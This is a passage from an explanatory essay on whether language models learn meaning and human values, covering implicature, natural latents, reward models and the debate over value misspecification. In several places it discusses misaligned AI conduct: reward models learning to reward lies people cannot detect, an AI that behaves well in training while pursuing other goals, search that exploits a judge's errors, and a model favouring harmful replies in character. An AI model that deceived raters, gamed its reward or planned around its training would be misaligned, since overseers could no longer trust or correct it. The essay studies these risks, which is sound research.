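The method worked better than chance in a simulation with three possible worlds and seven utterances. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) then tried a similar test on real language models and natural sentences. The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. They attribute the reversal to redundancy in human writing, which the original proof hadn't adequately allowed for. The experiment is good evidence that models' probabilities reflect entailment, but the proof relied on a false assumption about how people write.

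### From "some" to "not all"

Speakers often mean more than their sentences say. If Ann says, "Some of what I told Pete was true," most listeners would conclude that not all of it was, even though her sentence would also be true if all of it were. Philosophers call the conventional meaning of the words *linguistic meaning* and what Ann intends to communicate *speaker meaning*.

The *rational speech acts* model, which Merrill and colleagues generalise in their account of informative speakers, explains this as the listener reasoning about the speaker. For example, a listener may initially think it equally likely that all or only part of what Ann said was true. Ann can answer "some" or "all".

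1. A listener who takes words literally gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 after "some", because the word fits both. After "all", this listener is certain that everything was true.
2. Ann chooses words in proportion to how strongly they would lead this listener to the truth. If only part was true, she has to say "some". If everything was true, "all" has a weight of 1 and "some" has a weight of 1/2, so she says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third.
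3. A listener who knows how Ann chooses can work backwards from "some":

P(not all | "some") = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

The probability that not everything was true rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Setting α to 2 makes Ann choose more carefully and raises it to 83 per cent. If the listener had been 90 per cent sure that everything was true, the original calculation would raise the probability of "not all" only from 10 to 19 per cent. The listener's conclusion therefore depends on their beliefs about Ann as well as her words. The calculation also assumes that Ann wants to inform them. A listener who suspected her of misleading people would need a different model of how she chooses what to say.

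This model is about propositions, and it takes their literal meaning as given. A language model could reach the same conclusion without reasoning about Ann, because people who write "some" often go on to write as if they meant "not all". Piantadosi and Hill think language models probably do some implicit planning when they produce sentences, but correct answers about "some" wouldn't be enough to show that they do.

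### Why children need so few examples

Even if a model's vectors refer to the world, they may not divide it into the same categories as people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models could have partly alien concepts because their training is so unlike human experience. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, give a reason to expect models' concepts to match people's more closely, at least for ordinary objects.

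Wentworth and Lorell start from the fact that children can learn a word from a few examples, sometimes just one. If a child could see only pictures made of three black or white pixels, there would be 8 possible pictures and 256 ways to sort them into "dog" and "not dog". If every way of sorting them were a possible meaning of "dog", the child would need to hear the right label for all 8 pictures. With a million pixels, the number of possible pictures has about 300,000 digits, so no child could learn the word this way. They conclude that very few of the possible categories can be candidates for a word's meaning. A child who already groups dogs together only has to learn which word goes with the group.

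The argument is about children. A language model may see a common word millions of times, so it is under less pressure to consider only a few candidates. But Wentworth and Lorell also want to explain how two people can mean the same thing by a word, and they propose that word meanings are built from *natural latents*. A latent is something that an agent infers instead of observing directly, such as which species an animal belongs to. It is natural if it meets two conditions:

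- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, the observed features tell us nothing more about each other. If we know that an animal is a dog, for example, the shape of its ears shouldn't help us predict its bark.
- *Redundancy*: we can still identify the latent if we ignore any one feature. We can recognise a dog without seeing its tail.

For a latent Λ and features X₁ to Xₙ, the conditions are

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

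H(Λ | all features except Xᵢ) ≈ 0, for every i

where H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. If two agents also make the same predictions about new observations, and each has a latent that meets these conditions, then each agent's latent almost completely determines the other's. They could therefore use the same word for it, even if their minds work differently inside.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrated this with four measurements of each of about 150 iris flowers. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points. Each run's labels contained about 1.57 bits, roughly enough to choose among three equal groups. Knowing a flower's label from one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label from the other. This is a limited test of the theory, because the program assumed that the measurements were independent within each group, which guaranteed mediation.

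It is less clear whether the theory applies to a person and a language model. The proof requires both agents to make the same predictions about the same features, but a child predicts sights and sounds while a text-trained model predicts words. Wentworth and Lorell also don't yet know how to extend the proof to agents whose predictions agree only approximately.

### Chairs and sentences

Chairs are a harder case than dogs. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats look very different, but are grouped together because one person can sit on them. If the features are only shapes and materials, there may be no natural latent for "chair". Including an object's uses among its features might help, but then someone has to decide which uses count. Conceptual role theory has less trouble with chairs, because it treats them much like postage stamps. The concept of lying may have more in common with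 chairs than with dogs, since whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes.

Wentworth and Lorell sketch how their theory of natural latents could extend to some verbs. Just as a noun such as "teacup" might refer to a group of similar shapes, a verb such as "free fall" might refer to a group of similar movements. But for now the theory covers only concepts. They deliberately ignore speaker meaning, and they only hope that sentence meanings will be easy to construct from word meanings.

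The entailment test has the opposite limitation. It treats each sentence as a single unit, so "Ann lied to Pete" and "Pete lied to Ann" are two strings that are true in different worlds. A learner could in principle use the test to discover every entailment between sentences without representing Ann as a part of either of these two. The test therefore leaves open Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about systematicity.

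## What must a learner capture to grasp what people value?

Predicting text can teach a language model what people say about honesty, but it doesn't reward the model for giving answers people would want. Developers usually add that reward in post-training, basing it on people's choices.

### Learning from pairs of answers

In the most common method, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a single number, its reward. The *Bradley–Terry formula* links the rewards to the choices:

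P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose Pete asks a chatbot whether his poem is any good. If an honest answer has a reward of 2 and a flattering one has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the honest answer 73 per cent of the time. Each real choice then adjusts the rewards in proportion to the probability the formula gave the other answer. Choosing the honest answer widens the gap between the rewards with a strength of 0.27, and choosing the flattering one narrows it with a strength of 0.73. If people do choose the honest answer 73 per cent of the time, these adjustments cancel out and the gap stays at 1.

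Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model generally starts as a copy of a language model, so it can use directions that formed during text prediction. The vehicle and format may therefore stay the same even though the training signal changes.

Reducing people's preferences to a single number loses a lot of information. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the prediction unchanged, so we can't tell from the comparison whether either answer is good. A result of 73 per cent could mean that everyone slightly prefers honesty, or that about three quarters of people strongly prefer it and the rest strongly prefer flattery. Preferences can also be circular. If people choose honest answers over flattering ones, flattering over evasive, and evasive over honest, each 73 per cent of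 the time, the formula fits best when it gives all three the same reward and predicts 50 per cent for every pair.

The choices also come without reasons. People may have chosen the honest answer because it was shorter or better written, and a reward model could learn to reward those features instead of honesty.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people tend to choose what they value more. We can make this assumption visible by adding a number β for how reliably someone pursues their own preferences:

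P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The probability of choosing A is 73 per cent when β = 1 and the rewards for A and B are 2 and 1, and also when β = −1 and the rewards are −2 and −1. In the second case, the person values B more than A but tends to choose the option they value less.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which contains what the person values, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. If Ann always tells the truth, for example, all of these descriptions fit:

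| Ann's planner | What Ann values |
|---|---|
| Chooses what she wants most | Honesty |
| Chooses what she wants least | Lying |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever she wants | Nothing |

Observing Ann more doesn't help, because the result holds even for a learner that knows what she would do in every possible situation. The three descriptions make identical predictions, so a learner that only imitates Ann can use any of them. The difference matters when a learner acts for Ann with its own, better planning. If it adopted the values in the second row, it would lie on her behalf.

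When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the planner and the values takes only a few extra symbols, so the second description is about as simple as the first. They also argue that a realistic description would be longer than an absurd one like the third, because it has to specify how people go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce such details and classify them as errors.

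This second argument is a conjecture, and the program lengths depend on the programming language. But even someone who rejects the conjecture has to address the reversed description, which is simple in any ordinary programming language.

The same ambiguity affects research on models. When Gilg and colleagues converted Gemma's choices into utilities, they assumed that Gemma picks the task with the higher utility. A model with the opposite preferences that always picked the task it liked least would have made the same choices.

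### Assumptions about error and about the learner's role

People constantly interpret each other's behaviour, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest giving learners a small set of them.

Some assumptions describe how people make mistakes. Suppose Pete sets his alarm for six every night so that he can go running, but turns it off every morning and goes back to sleep. A learner that treats all mistakes as random would conclude that he prefers sleep, because random mistakes shouldn't happen every day. If the learner allows for people giving too much weight to the immediate future, it can conclude that he values running but fails to act on it. Owain Evans and colleagues built learners that infer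 such biases together with a person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another project that first assumes that people make only random mistakes, then adjusts the planner to fit someone whose mistakes are systematic.

These methods still need someone to decide what counts as a mistake, and people don't always agree. Psychologists found that participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle in decision theory, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their own values. There may be no single correct way to divide a person's behaviour into values and errors.

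Other assumptions concern the learner's role. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating a person and a machine as partners in a game. Both score points according to what the person values, but only the person knows what that is. The machine therefore has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach it. If Pete knows that an assistant is trying to learn from him, his "no" is better evidence of what he values than his reaching for the alarm clock half asleep. A listener similarly relies on a speaker's wish to be understood when working out what "some" means.

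The game makes some behaviour more informative, but the machine still needs an accurate model of how Pete's actions relate to his values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that a learner with the wrong model of a person can make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

A language model has evidence that these earlier learners lacked, because people write about their regrets, excuses and bad habits. It could learn from novels and advice columns that someone who keeps turning off his alarm may still want to run. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to writing, because writing is a kind of behaviour. To treat "I wish I'd got up" as evidence of what Pete values, the model must assume that he is sincere and that his considered opinion matters more than what he does when the alarm rings.

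### Values about things nobody can check

Pete doesn't want Ann to lie to him, even if he would never find out. But if he compares two answers and one contains a convincing lie, he may well choose that one. A reward model trained on his choices would learn to reward lies he can't detect, even though he is neither irrational nor confused about what he wants.

John Wentworth discusses this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). In one of his examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide that the pictures don't show, so people rank it as highly as a peaceful one. When pictures do show mass graves, people rank those worlds low. The AI could learn from these rankings that people want genocides kept out of the news.

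The obvious solution is to tell the AI to satisfy people's actual values and not their estimates of whether those values have been satisfied. Wentworth explains why this is difficult even for an ideally rational person, who chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | a]

Here X stands for everything in the person's model of the world, u measures how much they value it, and E averages over what they don't know. People infer most of X instead of observing it directly, including trees, other people and other people's happiness. The person's choices depend on the average, but they care about u(X) itself, which they may never learn. For example, someone can want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily and never find out whether the friend is.

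A person's model of the world may include things that don't exist. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy doesn't merely want to believe they are happy, but there are no ghosts for an AI to help. The model may also leave out things that do exist. People who lived before modern science had no concept of genetic engineering, and so no ready-made opinion about it. An AI that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes, but the AI's own model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values.

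Wentworth therefore thinks that finding what people's concepts refer to is harder than learning how much they value those things. A learner has to match Pete's concept of a lie to something in its own model before it can learn that Pete dislikes lies. This matching is easier for concepts such as "tree", which track patterns that any observer could discover. Natural latents are Wentworth's later attempt to say which patterns those are.

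Choices also reveal nothing about how much a person values things those choices can't affect. Most people care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet, but they may never act in a way that shows it. De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls this the value generalization problem, because an AI has to predict the rest of a person's values from the limited sample their behaviour provides.

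Language models make some of this easier. They learn words for things that nobody can see, and they learn from text in which people express concern for strangers that no choice would reveal. The models' truth directions might also help to distinguish an honest answer from one that only seems honest, but if those directions track what people commonly believe, they could fail when Pete is deceived.

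### Did language models make values easier to specify?

The dispute about whether language models have solved part of this problem goes back to a thought experiment. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a device that can make any outcome happen but doesn't understand English. Its owner uses a wheelchair and can't reach his mother, who is trapped in a burning building. He tells the device to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The device makes the gas main explode, which flings her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

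Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality, because any value it leaves out could turn out to matter. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states the general claim more carefully, saying that an AI that had to act well without learning anything further from people would need preferences containing a large amount of information.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made this problem look easier. In his essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he distinguishes specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from making an AI pursue the outcomes it rates highly. Barnett claims that MIRI researchers had described both tasks as difficult. For example, Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

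GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett argued that such a model was close to being the function. People could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good, whereas an AI that understood human values but kept silent or lied about them would be no use for this purpose. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand them.

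Yudkowsky replied that he had always distinguished between predicting what people want and wanting it too, and that only the second was hard. In 2024 he added a note to his original essay saying that its point was how much information an AI's preferences would need to contain. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, makes a similar distinction. For example, people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but knowing this doesn't make them object to contraception.

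Part of the disagreement is about how much it helps to have a function that people can query. One participant summed up Barnett's point as a very short program that asks GPT what is good. If making an AI care about the right thing means hitting a small target, a short description of the target should help. A critic answered that "phone a random person and ask them what's good" is also a short program but doesn't solve alignment. Others thought this comparison unfair, because a person on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

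The critics argue for treating beliefs and preferences differently mainly because reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly about people will probably reason badly about economics too, so training that improves its predictions tends to fix both. Caring less about people needn't make its predictions worse. Another commenter objected that developers choose what training corrects. If half the training examples reward good behaviour, training penalises bad preferences as much as false beliefs.

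The reply was that training rewards only behaviour. Suppose developers want an AI to maximise the number of diamonds in the universe, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants, it will make diamonds throughout training, which will then have nothing to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in people, whose behaviour also fits more than one goal. Such a mismatch is a serious possibility for an AI that can plan around its own training, but the example doesn't show how likely training is to produce such an AI.

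It also matters how accurate the function has to be. Barnett thinks an ordinary person's judgement is a reasonable standard, and points out that Yudkowsky, in his essay, asks for the judgements that "you would make". Abram Demski, in a 2021 follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, argues that an approximate function is almost never good enough once an AI searches for the options that score highest. Suppose a judge rates plans well but mistakenly gives one plan in a thousand a score higher than any correct score. A randomly chosen plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of these mistakes. If the AI picks the highest-scoring of a thousand plans, the chance that it picks a mistake is 63 per cent, and with ten thousand plans it is over 99.99 per cent. These numbers depend on the mistakes being extreme, but they show why a function can work well for answering questions and badly as a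 target for search.

In the experiments on language models, even a small model's morality ratings closely matched people's, which supports Barnett's claim about specifying ordinary judgements. But Gemma's preference vector favoured harmful replies when the model played an evil character, which supports Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people want and wanting it.

One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Preference vectors are some of the first direct evidence, and they suggest that at least one model has states that drive its choices. Vojta Kovarik, who largely shares MIRI's position, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thinks the real difficulty is making powerful AIs care robustly, with no other goals, no confusion between approval and what people want, and values that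 hold under much stronger optimisation. He said he would be more optimistic if nobody could trick models into breaking their rules, even without extra filters.

Neither side has changed its position since. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book in September 2025 whose thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope, he again drew an analogy to human evolution. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique of the book by Barnett and two co-authors, titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

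### Would solving meaning also solve values?

*Informal semantics and Orders* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a good enough theory of meaning would also cover values, because goals and values are themselves concepts. It proposes that every concept has many versions and that people understand a concept by ordering its versions according to some goal. For example, "beast" can mean a cruel person, a brilliant chess player, a difficult task or any animal. If the goal is to describe someone's deepest qualities, the cruel person comes first and the animal near the end. Other goals give other orders, and combining enough of them is supposed to reveal the concept's structure.

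The essay acknowledges that the idea is vague and may look like hand-waving. The theory lacks its most important part, a rule for combining the orders, so it doesn't yet make testable predictions. It may also be circular. If understanding a concept depends on having the right goals, a learner would need some human values before it could learn what human words mean.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, reach a similar conclusion with a more developed theory. They treat a concept as everything a thing signifies together with everything that signifies it. Fairness, for example, consists of its connections with impartiality, effort, reward and so on. Because language models learn such connections from a whole society's writing, Pock and colleagues argue that models are aligned with human values "in concept" even without post-training. They think post-training may be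 counterproductive under some ethical theories. If a model says there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news, they suggest we might treat this as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society before we correct it as an error.

That may be a good way to study morality, but it doesn't settle how a model should act. Pock and colleagues describe a society's shared meanings as constantly in conflict with one another. A model that represents all of them still has no basis for acting on some rather than others.

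The claim is more plausible if it covers only what moral sentences mean. Gibbard's theory shows how factual and moral sentences could share a format, so a learner that could interpret every sentence would also know what "lying is wrong" implies. But that learner might still lie, and it might not know which of Pete's choices to treat as mistakes.

### What one learning approach would have to capture

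Language models already learn from both text and preferences, so a single approach could combine the two. The table lists what that approach would have to capture and where each part could come from.

| What the learner has to capture | Which signal supplies it |
|---|---|
| The concepts people use for what they value, such as honesty | Text prediction, for most familiar concepts |
| Who did what to whom, and whether a claim is true | Text prediction in part, though the model may be tracking common belief instead of truth |
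| What someone wants when their instructions are incomplete | Both in part: text shows how people understand each other, and raters favour answers that do what they meant |
| How people rank familiar outcomes | Both, though preference data doesn't say why people chose as they did |
| How far people disagree, and how strongly | Text prediction in part; a single reward per answer hides it |
| Which choices are mistakes | Neither: text contains people's opinions on this, but someone has to decide which opinions count |
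| Facts that people care about but can't check | Neither: text supplies the concepts, but preference data rewards whatever looks right to the rater |
| A tendency to act on these values | Preference data, in situations similar to the training examples |
| The same tendency in new roles, in unfamiliar situations and under strong optimisation | Neither reliably |
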